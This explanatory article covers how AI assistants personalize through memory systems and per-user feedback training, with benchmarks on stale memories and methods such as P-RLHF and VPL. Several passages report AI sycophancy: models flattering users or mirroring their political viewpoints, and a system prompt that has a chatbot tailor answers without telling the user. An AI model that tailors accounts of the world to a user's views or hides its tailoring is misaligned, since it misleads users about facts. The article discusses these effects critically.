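# How AI assistants adapt to individual users through feedback and memory, and the risks

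## What it means for an assistant to adapt to one person

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can be personalized, meaning that their behavior changes for one user based on information about that user. The information may be a note the user typed into a settings page, details the assistant kept from earlier conversations (its memory), or a record of which answers the user liked. Hundreds of millions of people now use services with some form of personalization, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues note in *PRISM-X* (2026). Personalization can spare users from explaining themselves again in every conversation, but it also raises concerns about flattery, manipulation, privacy and dependence.

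An experiment on ChatGPT gives a sense of how much a stored record can matter. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) invented two Americans. One put gun rights before gun control, wanted abortion to be illegal, opposed diversity programs and worried about vaccination. The other held the opposite view on each issue. Neither named a party. Each then asked in a new chat, "What are 3 things we can do to improve America?"

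With these views in ChatGPT's memory, both answers recommended better education, for different reasons. The first person read that schools should teach national history, values and civics to unite the country, and that wealth should stay in local communities. The second read about public schools in underserved areas, affordable college and more diversity programs. The researchers also typed the four statements into ChatGPT's "custom instructions", a settings box for information the user wants it to use. This time the first answer recommended border barriers and term limits for Congress, and the second recommended automatic voter registration and clean energy. None of the four statements was about immigration, elections or energy, so the model had extrapolated a broader political outlook from them.

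The model was GPT-4o, now an old one, and the researchers asked this question only once in each setup, so chance explains some of the difference. A newer model shows the same effect on a more harmless subject. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Luna ten times to name a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memory, it named four different people, most often the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. They then gave it access to the history of a French-speaking user who admired the American jazz guitarist Pat Metheny. With four of the five memory systems tested, it named Metheny all ten times, and in several answers it chose him to represent France.

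### Basic terms

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a set of probabilities. Identical requests can therefore produce different answers, so showing that a model treats two users differently requires comparing many answers for each. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering, and varied only the user's stored first name. The mix of teaching and engineering projects shifted with the name, but the difference disappeared when they replaced "5" with "some".

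The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. In recent models it exceeds a million tokens (word fragments), enough for a long history of conversations. The system prompt is text that an assistant's operator places in that window before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalization over time, includes a system prompt written for personalization. It instructs the chatbot to use only personal details relevant to the request. For example, when a mathematics graduate and practicing Buddhist wants career advice, the degree matters more than the religion. The prompt also instructs the chatbot to work in such details without announcing what it knows, so the user may have no way of telling that an answer was tailored.

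A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its probabilities. Developers set them in training, partly using human judgments. A preference comparison records which of two answers to the same request a person preferred. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will approve of an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then adjust the language model's parameters so that the reward model predicts higher approval for its answers.

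Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of sycophancy in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Agreement sycophancy is overly affirming or flattering behavior, while perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint in how a model presents a subject. A model can mirror a viewpoint this way without praising anyone or endorsing anything. A user model is the information a system holds about a person and uses to predict what suits them. It may be a paragraph of plain text or a list of learned numbers.

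Nearly every assistant has been trained on human preferences, but this alone does not make it personalized. In ordinary RLHF, the developer pools everyone's comparisons, each consisting of a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_1$ and a rejected answer $y_2$, and fits one scoring function to all of them. Personalized training also records the person who made each choice, $u$, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. The distinction is not entirely sharp. As Kirk and colleagues point out in *PRISM-X*, people with different tastes also tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled data can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question usually like, without knowing who is asking.

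Companies and countries adapt models too. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) calls this customization and distinguishes it from personalization. Its examples include models adapted to legal or medical text, a chatbot trained on Chinese internet data, and the Alan Turing Institute's proposal for a "sovereign" British model. A model customized for legal text may suit lawyers better than a general one, but it doesn't adapt to individual lawyers.

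### Style, knowledge and values

The same 2023 paper divides personalization into three kinds. In preference personalization, the assistant adapts how it communicates, such as how long, formal or technical its responses are. In knowledge personalization, it remembers facts about the user and applies them. In value personalization, it adapts to the user's values or ideology.

A wish for short answers belongs to the first kind and is among the easiest to accommodate. The user can see at once whether the assistant complied, and the choice doesn't affect anyone else. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, classes length, tone and format as clearly appropriate to personalize. But brevity has a limit, because a shortened answer about drug doses can lose its warning. Gârbacea wants safety-critical information to stay the same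 for everyone, whatever they prefer.

A vegetarian diet is mostly a fact about the user, and it changes which answers are right. A chicken recipe is a bad answer for this person however good the recipe. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, uses this very case: one test is whether a request for meal ideas from someone who once wrote "I'm vegetarian" produces vegetarian dishes. The announcement also has a question about which part to buy for an underwater flash. Without memory, ChatGPT produced a general shopping list and left the user to check what fits what. With memory of the user's camera, housing and lights, it named a specific trigger and added that probably no single one would work fully with both of the user's lights. (A company picks its own best examples, but this one does show what knowledge of a user is good for.)

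A diet can also express a value. Someone who gave up meat out of concern for animals would presumably want the assistant to remember it when planning dinner. It is much less clear whether that person also wants a more critical account of livestock farming than other people get, and a record of the diet alone does not settle the question. An assistant can use the same record as a fact about the user in one request and as evidence of the user's values in the next.

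Adapting to a user's political outlook poses a difficulty from the start, but there is a respectable argument for doing it. Requests for advice often have no single correct answer, and an assistant that weighs considerations the same way for everyone is still choosing a particular weighting. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) therefore proposes representing each user by a profile of basic values, based on a scheme from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and applying only the values relevant to the request. Someone who prizes security and someone who prizes novelty could then get different advice about the same job offer, which seems unobjectionable.

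Adaptation becomes a problem when a user asks for an account of the world. Someone who asks how immigration affects wages wants, at least in part, an accurate answer. Gârbacea holds that factual accuracy must not vary between users and that value-laden topics need safeguards, but political questions tend to mix facts and values, and an answer can mislead through selection and emphasis even if every sentence in it is true. There is also no neutral test that separates good adaptation from bad. Jain and colleagues concede that the point at which mirroring a perspective becomes "excessive" depends on a normative judgment, so two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether an answer is personalization or perspective sycophancy.

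Few people fill in a questionnaire about their values, so an assistant usually has to infer them. Kirk and colleagues, in 2023, cite a system that scored speakers' values from single remarks. It counted "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence, and making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign that the parent values power and conformity. A wrong guess about values can tilt many later answers in ways the user never notices, whereas a wrong guess about preferred length causes only brief irritation. Kirk and colleagues propose letting users tailor an assistant only within limits that governments and companies set.

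### Two technical routes

Tan and colleagues write the production of an answer as

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, r)$$

where $q$ is the user's request, $r$ is whatever the system has retrieved from memory and placed beside it, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the answer $y$ is a random draw from the resulting probabilities. If two people type the same $q$ and face different probabilities, then either $r$ or $\theta$ must differ between them. Those are the two routes to personalization. *YNTP-100* (2025) calls the first external, since the model itself stays frozen, and the second internal.

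On the first route, the system gives the model text about the user. It can insert a standing summary, or search a store of past conversations and add the passages that seem relevant. All users share one model, updates to the record take effect with the next message, and a person can in principle read the text and object to it. But the system has to condense a long history to fit it in the prompt, which loses detail. Gârbacea also writes that text in a prompt can guide a model's surface behavior but does not easily change how it reasons.

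The second route changes parameters. In the simplest version, the developer trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, on one user's data, and the system loads it whenever that user appears. This can capture tastes that the user shows in choices but has never put into words. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such training needs a lot of data from each person, which is often scarce, can fit that person's quirks too closely, and takes far more computation. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes a way to reduce the computation, in which a second network reads a user's profile and generates the adapter in one step, with no separate training run for each user.

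Some methods fall between the two. The personalized model in *PRISM-X* learns ten vectors for each user and places them in front of the request, where a written profile would otherwise go. Because these vectors are numbers learned in training, no user could read them and spot a mistake.

Deployed assistants mostly adapt to a user by putting information about them into the system prompt. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the commercial systems that have adopted lasting memory. This complicates testing, because researchers often send questions straight to a model with no user record attached. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that identical prompts can get different responses in real people's ChatGPT or Gemini sessions.

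### The argument from differing preferences

The case for personalization starts from the observation that people want different things, often for good reason. In Gârbacea's examples, a software engineer fixing live code and a student learning about loops for the first time need different explanations of the same error, and a doctor and a patient need different explanations of the same test result.

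Training on pooled ratings handles differences between users badly. Suppose 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like answers with careful caveats. A reward model fitted to all their ratings will tend to score directness higher, and training then pushes the assistant toward directness for everyone, including the 40% who prefer caveats. If there are three such traits, each split 60 to 40 and independent of the others, only about 22% of users (0.6 cubed) are in the majority on all three, so most people are in the minority on at least one.

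Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about voting. It shows that no rule for merging individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet four modest-looking conditions: the collective ranking is consistent, it respects unanimous preferences, its order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person dictates it. Gârbacea grants that the theorem does not strictly apply, because RLHF works with continuous scores. The theorem serves as an analogy, and the argument depends only on the weaker claim that any way of averaging involves a choice about whose taste counts.

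Some influential early systems reflected the taste of very few people. In a 2023 review, Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Training typically relied on fewer than 100 paid raters, most of them in the United States. In one dataset the five busiest contractors supplied half of the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. On this view, the supposedly neutral assistant was already personalized to people other than its user. However, these datasets date from before 2023, so they are weak evidence about who rates answers for current models.

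If the raters are few and unrepresentative, the figures also support recruiting more of them from more places and continuing to pool their ratings. But the argument for adapting to each person holds only if even a perfectly representative average would fit individuals poorly. This seems plainly true for style and background knowledge but is harder to assess for values, partly because people may reasonably want some things from an assistant, such as its account of the facts, to be the same for everyone.

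Two of the objections Gârbacea considers bear directly on this argument. The first is that pooled models already satisfy most of their users, so the gain from personalization may not justify the cost and the risk. Gârbacea replies that these users have never seen the alternative, and that a high average can hide a badly served minority. That is fair, but it shows only that satisfaction figures cannot settle whether personalization is worthwhile. The second objection is that shared behavior makes an assistant accountable, because an auditor cannot examine it once and report what it does if it acts differently for each of a billion people. Gârbacea answers that style and emphasis can vary while commitments to accuracy and safety stay fixed. This works as long as somebody can tell a change in emphasis from a loss of accuracy, which is not easy in the two answers about improving America.

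## How an assistant stores and uses memories of a user

Most assistants rely on a separate memory system, which saves text about a user and supplies it to the model in later conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into three parts. Extraction turns conversations into short snippets, retrieval finds the snippets relevant to a new request, and formatting inserts them into the model's input. Commercial assistants also have to select what is worth keeping and update it as the user's life changes.

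### A trip to Singapore, step by step

Suppose a user who lives in California asks in May 2026 for help planning a July work trip to Singapore, with a few free days at the end. OpenAI uses a similar trip to illustrate ChatGPT's memory, and the example shows where each step can fail.

The system first has to detect that the message contains something worth keeping. An instruction such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July" makes this easy, but people mostly mention their plans in passing. Mem0, a widely used memory system for developers, therefore runs a language model over every exchange. The model receives the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and it writes out candidate facts (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025). A good candidate would be "User is traveling to Singapore for work in July 2026", which includes the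 year so that anyone reading the note later can tell whether the trip is over.

Mem0 then compares the candidate with the ten most similar memories it already holds. Each stored memory has an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model then adds the fact as a new memory, updates an existing memory that the fact complements, deletes a memory that the fact contradicts, or changes nothing. If the user writes in June that the client has called off the meeting, the model should delete the memory of the July trip. Some systems also consolidate memories between conversations by reprocessing many chats and rewriting what they hold about the user.

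When the user next asks which lens to pack for July, the system computes an embedding of the request and retrieves the memories closest to it, which should include the trip. The system is less likely to retrieve that memory for "Help me find something for take-out tonight that's still open", because the request has little in common with a note about business travel, even though the answer depends on where the user is. Including a summary with every request avoids this problem, but the summary takes up space and adds irrelevant details. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history when context is likely to improve the answer, rather than for every response.

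Formatting the retrieved memories is the simplest step. Bensal and colleagues, for instance, put them in a bulleted list before the question. The memories are then ordinary text in the prompt, which the model may use well, overlook or rely on too heavily.

A user who went to Singapore in July has no reason to tell the assistant in August that the trip is over. In OpenAI's example of a stale memory, the user asks for take-out that evening, and ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends McDonald's delivery. With an up-to-date memory, it suggests restaurants near the user's home in California. The system should have changed "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Deleting the note would also be a mistake, because the user may want to find a good restaurant again or recommend a hotel to a colleague. Some details from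 the planning, such as the user's need for strong air conditioning, should stay unchanged after the trip. A system therefore has to estimate how long each fact will stay true, and it can't rely on dates alone even in simple cases, since people cancel trips.

### Three generations of ChatGPT memory

OpenAI launched "saved memories" in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues to do so, usually an explicit instruction from the user. OpenAI now compares this to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The memories also became outdated because no process revised them.

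In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which draws on many past chats and can pick up facts the user never asked ChatGPT to remember. This first version supplemented the saved list, and OpenAI says it was never good enough to work alone. The rebuilt system of June 2026 no longer needs the list. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, it writes a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI also reduced the computing power dreaming needs for free users to about a fifth of what it was, which let it extend background memory to them, as Engadget reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Some users can still switch back to the old list.

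OpenAI has three aims for memory: to carry useful context forward, to follow the user's preferences and constraints, and to stay current over time. It tested each of them. The Decoder gives the results:

| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | – | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These gains are large, but OpenAI designed both the system and the tests, and it compared ChatGPT only with earlier versions of itself. Even in 2026, about a quarter of the answers that depended on the passage of time were wrong. The recall test measures whether answers correctly use relevant context, so it would not show how often ChatGPT brings up a memory where it doesn't belong.

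### Claude, Gemini and Meta AI

Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction from OpenAI. Claude used to write a summary of the user's chats and refresh it every 24 hours. It now saves individual topics while the user is chatting, a change that Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026) dates to August 25. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these topics as short files that the user can read and edit. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude can use the new date in the next conversation. Anthropic's approach picks up a plainly stated change sooner, but OpenAI's background synthesis is presumably better at combining hints from many conversations.

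On paid plans, Claude also has a separate function that searches old chats for specific details on request. The search is visible in the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that each project (a workspace for related chats) has its own memory, which Claude does not use in other projects. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. A gluten allergy counts as health information, so Claude will take it into account in later meal plans only if the user has switched on memory for sensitive topics.

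A user can connect Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube through a feature called Personal Intelligence. Gemini can then find the hotel reservation for a trip without being told about it. One person's emails and photos often exceed a context window of a million tokens many times over. In the Google paper *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) calls the solution "context packing", in which the model runs several searches and the system condenses the results to fit. If the user asks for restaurants near the hotel, for example, Gemini looks up the booking and checks past restaurant reservations to learn what the user likes. Gemini can also use past chats and the user's instructions. As of November 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence* lists the feature as a beta that is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

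Meta began adding memory to one-to-one chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp and Messenger in late 2024, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). The design resembles ChatGPT's saved memories. Meta AI saves a detail when the user asks it to or when it recognizes a relevant one, and the notice "Memory updated" appears under the message. Much of its user model also comes from information the user never gave the assistant. A Meta help page lists the user's age, gender and location, along with interests inferred from activity on Meta's products, including the ads the user views.

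### Mem0, Zep and MemOS

The companies publish little about how these systems work internally. Developers of stand-alone memory systems publish more. Three popular stand-alone systems differ mainly in how they treat time and what form they store memories in.

In its basic form, Mem0 stores plain sentences and retrieves them by embedding. This takes little computation, and the sentences are easy to inspect. However, deleting a contradicted fact also erases the history, so after a user moves from Boston to Denver, the store may no longer mention Boston. Chhikara and colleagues also describe a version that stores a graph, with people, places and things as nodes connected by labeled links, as in "Alice, lives in, San Francisco". This version keeps outdated links but marks them as invalid. To answer a request, it finds the nodes that the request mentions and follows their links. It also compares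 the whole request with the text of every link.

Zep builds a graph from the start, with three layers that *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes: the raw messages, the facts extracted from them, and summaries of clusters of related items. Each fact has four timestamps: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system created the entry, and when the system retired it. The entry for the Singapore trip might be created in May and record a stay from July 12 to July 24. When a new fact conflicts with an old one, Zep ends the old fact's period of validity instead of overwriting it, as *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) credits this design with answering "where did the user live in February?" correctly even after a move. Zep searches by embedding, by keyword and by following links in the graph. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) objects that Zep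 ignores time when it searches. If that is right, the dates help only when the answering model reads them and draws the right conclusion.

*MemOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) is modelled on computer operating systems, which allocate storage and keep track of who may use it. It stores each memory with a record of its origin and version. A memory can also have an expiry rule, so a preference that matters for only one task can lapse when the task is finished. MemOS keeps memories in three forms. Plaintext memory is ordinary text. Activation memory consists of intermediate results that a model computes while reading, saved so that it doesn't have to read the same text again. Parameter memory is knowledge in the model's own parameters. The system can convert one form into another, for example by compressing long-standing knowledge into parameters. That would make supplying text about a user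 harder to distinguish from training on it, and the user could no longer read what was stored.

The Mem0 and MemOS papers each report the best results for their own system on LOCOMO, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) about ten long conversations. Chhikara and colleagues reported that Mem0 scored 26% higher than OpenAI's memory in relative terms, and Li and colleagues reported that MemOS scored higher than Mem0, Zep and OpenAI's memory. Developers who test their own products tend to get results that favor them. The conversations also average only about 26,000 tokens, which fit easily into a current context window. A more meaningful result is that Mem0 used over 90% fewer tokens than a model that reads the whole conversation each time, which matters to a company that pays for every token.

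### How memories go wrong

A memory is stale if it was true when the system stored it but no longer is. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini can miss major changes in a person's life, so it may, for example, suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. Two memories are contradictory if they cannot both be true at the same time, such as one that says the user lives in Seattle and another that says the user lives in Portland. Staleness often leads to contradiction because the system stores the new fact without retiring the old one. Retrieval by similarity ignores age, so an old statement that closely matches the request can outrank a newer one. *TransMem* (2026) points out that even when the system retrieves both, the model receives two separate snippets and must infer that one replaced the other. The paper proposes storing the change as its own record.

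An assistant can infer a memory that was never true. Venkatachary describes two examples with Gemini. It can suggest more heavy metal concerts after finding a receipt for tickets, although the user bought them as a present for a brother. It may also recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day, because it often treats a record of a purchase as proof that the user kept the item.

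An over-compressed memory is true but omits something the assistant needs to answer well. For example, "likes hiking" could come from a message in which the user said they liked short hikes before a knee operation. In one of Bensal and colleagues' tests, Mem0 reduced conversations of up to eight messages to an average of 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens. Such memories can keep a user's mistaken belief but drop the assistant's correction, which the researchers link to increased sycophancy.

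An assistant that discarded memories sooner would rely on fewer outdated ones but make other errors. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyzed 1,554 histories of a persona's interest in some category. The interest kept recurring in 77% of them and faded in 13%. A short burst of interest is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting hobby. A system that discarded every old preference would be wrong much more often than one that kept them all, though it might avoid some of the more painful mistakes.

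### Tests with changing facts

Older benchmarks mostly checked whether a system could find something the user had said. Several from 2026 check whether it notices that the statement no longer holds. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later message undermines an earlier one without mentioning it. A user who cycles to work every day reports months later a leg broken at basketball, and then asks for a commute plan. In the researchers' notation,

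$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

where $v_o(a)$ is the old belief about some attribute $a$ of the user, here how the person commutes. The new message $m_n$, combined with common knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, implies that the old belief is false. A further condition is that no message states this outright.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored only 15.7%. Accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the old and new messages concerned the same attribute, such as the user's home city, Gemini answered correctly 92% of the time if asked directly whether the old fact still held. It answered correctly only 30% of the time if the question assumed the old fact, as in a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". So the model could often detect the change but still accepted a false premise.

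GPT-4o-mini scored 8.3% with the memory system Mem0 and 6.0% with Zep, against 8.7% without a memory system. These scores are little evidence of how Mem0 or Zep would perform with a current model, because GPT-4o-mini is old and weak, and the version without memory had an easier task: the researchers shortened its input while keeping the relevant messages. A closer analysis of LightMem, another memory system, is more informative. When new information arrived, the outdated memory was among the three entries LightMem recalled in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those outdated memories for an update.

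Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that checks which older memories each new piece of information affects, including memories on related subjects. If the user moves to another city, for example, it checks memories about their commute. With the same weak model, the prototype reached 68.0%, which suggests that much of the problem lies in when and how systems update their memories. It still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on natural requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one. Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, the user finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might be on vacation, so it would be more sensible to ask.

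Preferences are harder still, because a life event may or may not change them. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) first measured how often such changes happen in real life. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that assumed that every life event changed several preferences would therefore probably be wrong most of the time.

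The researchers then generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, without ever saying so. The model must choose among five replies, one of which fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. That figure does not describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without the history. The models did nearly as badly on preferences that had never changed, with an average difference of 2.7 percentage points. Of their wrong answers, 29.2% matched the outdated preference, slightly more than the 25% an even spread would give.

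A smaller test on 200 questions gives stronger evidence that models fail to update. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help, so finding the evidence was not the problem. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. It therefore helps to tell an assistant plainly that something has changed, although Venkatachary concedes that Gemini sometimes misses corrections and may suggest a steakhouse a week after the user has mentioned not usually eating steak.

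Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMem*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about where the problem lies. They generated 15 months of activity in 16 apps for each of ten invented users, and found that over 93% of failures came from what the memory system retrieved, not from the model that wrote the answer. None of the five systems they tested both kept the facts that stayed true and replaced those that changed. The difference probably comes from the test histories. Each *HorizonBench* history averages about 163,000 tokens, so most current models can read all of it, and the remaining difficulty is drawing the right inference. The *DynamicMem* histories average 2.2 million tokens, with the evidence scattered across purchases, messages and workouts, so a system can easily miss the relevant entries. An assistant connected to years of someone's email faces both difficulties.

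## Training a model on one person's feedback

A memory system changes only the text that a model reads. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to explain why it is better, so they never write down some of their preferences. Several research groups have therefore built systems that learn from one person's choices. Most modify the reward model of ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's choices.

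### What pooling loses

A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

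Suppose answers differ only in brevity and warmth. Answer A is short and rather cool, with a brevity of 0.9 and a warmth of 0.2. Answer B is longer and friendlier, with a brevity of 0.3 and a warmth of 0.8. An answer's score for each user is the sum of these two values, weighted by how much the user cares about each quality. Ruth cares mostly about brevity, so her weights are 1 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth. Omar cares mostly about warmth, so his are 0.2 for brevity and 1 for warmth.

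| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (1, 0.2) | 0.94 | 0.46 | 62% |
| Omar (0.2, 1) | 0.38 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Their average (0.6, 0.6) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 50% |

Ruth and Omar prefer different answers, each by 0.48, but a reward model with their average weights gives both answers the same score, so it lacks the information an assistant would need to please either of them.

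If seven in ten users are like Ruth, answer A wins about 55% of all comparisons. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that a reward model fitted freely to pooled data reproduces this share, and they liken the result to majority voting. They also prove that the pooled estimate is further from the minority's preference than from the majority's. In this example, it is off by 16 percentage points for people like Omar and 7 for people like Ruth.

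Li and colleagues accept that pooling may be reasonable for preferences that people share, such as for factual answers. But people differ on how long answers should be. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, summarized the preferences of 5,000 ChatGPT users from their conversations. About 50% favored long, informative answers, 36% favored concise ones, and the rest showed no clear preference.

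### Personalized RLHF

Personalized RLHF (P-RLHF), a framework by Li and colleagues, uses one language model for all users and adds a small user model. The user model converts a person's ID number into a user embedding, a set of learned vectors like the ten that *PRISM-X* places before each user's request.

Training relies on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as a measure of how far training has raised that answer's probability. For a user $u$ who preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, the difference in reward is

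$$m(u) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_P(y_1 \mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_P(y_2 \mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_P$ is the personalized one, and $\beta$ controls how far the second may drift from the first. The personalized version, P-DPO, minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(m(u)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(m(u_0)\big)\Big]$$

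averaged over all comparisons. The symbol $u_0$ stands for an unknown user. Each comparison therefore does two jobs: it trains the embedding of the person who made it, and it trains a generic embedding that reflects everyone's choices. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance, usually 0.5. When the researchers set it to 1, which removes the generic part, accuracy for new users fluctuated wildly during training.

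Learning a separate embedding for every user takes a lot of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Kirk and colleagues personalized, ten vectors hold 40,960 of them. P-RLHF can instead build each embedding from a shared bank:

$$e_i = V w_i$$

Here $V$ holds $K$ components, each the size of a full embedding, and $w_i$ holds user $i$'s $K$ weights. With ten components, each additional user adds only ten numbers. Users also benefit from each other's data because they share the components. When one user picks short answers, that choice helps train a component that is also used for others who prefer them. The user model has less than a tenth as many trainable parameters as the language model, so P-DPO takes little more compute than ordinary DPO and far less than training a separate model for each user.

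A new user starts with the generic embedding, so the assistant isn't personalized at first. If the user has written something about themselves, the system can add that text, but it can learn unstated tastes only through further training.

In an experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, Li and colleagues took ten workers who had compared summaries and replaced their judgments with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. P-DPO correctly predicted 91% of these workers' choices, compared with 59% for ordinary DPO. For the three who preferred shorter summaries, P-DPO predicted 94% and ordinary DPO 25%. For workers outside the training data, both methods predicted only about 55%.

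The model also learned to write empty summaries for the three workers who always preferred shorter ones. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because an empty summary is the best possible one under the rule they simulated, and the model had never seen an empty example. But a real person who picks the shorter of two summaries doesn't want an empty one. A preference comparison shows which of two answers someone prefers, but not how far the model should go in that direction.

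The experiment also used over 2,000 comparisons per worker, more than most people will ever give an assistant. The researchers' test on real preferences used far less data, with 6,431 training comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people in 75 countries. GPT-4o played the part of each user and judged the answers. P-DPO's answers won 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons with those of an ordinary DPO model that had the same written information about users. However, ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. Without the written information, P-DPO won 51% of the same comparisons, which may be no advantage, although it won 65% in a larger sample of 70 users. Kirk and colleagues later tested P-DPO with 530 of the real participants, who liked it only marginally better than a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences.

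### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents VPL, a method that adapts to each new user without further training. An encoder network reads a handful of one person's comparisons and outputs a latent variable $z$, a list of numbers that represents the person's unobserved tastes. The reward model takes $z$ as an additional input, so it can score the same answer high for one person and low for another.

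A few choices leave plenty of room for doubt. Someone who picked answer A over answer B may love brevity or may simply find warmth annoying. The encoder therefore outputs a probability distribution over $z$, with a mean and a variance for each of its dimensions. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big)\big] - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

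where $D_u$ is the set of comparisons from user $u$, $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ is a standard distribution that is the same for everybody. The first term is large when the reward model predicts the user's choices well. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's output for this user moves away from the standard distribution, which discourages it from reading too much into a few choices. The constant $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty.

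To train the system, a developer needs several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them, but no other personal information. A new user then answers two to eight questions from a fixed set, and the encoder computes $z$ without changing the model's parameters. If the user answers at random, VPL predicts about as well as an ordinary reward model. Poddar and colleagues needed only a few graphics processors, partly because they computed the language model's representation of each response once and reused it.

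Rewards learned from comparisons can also be far larger for one user than for another, because comparisons reflect only the difference between two scores. Scores of 100 and 50, for example, fit the same comparisons as scores of 50 and 0. These mismatched scales make it unstable to train one model to satisfy all users. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw reward with a value between 0 and 1, the probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data.

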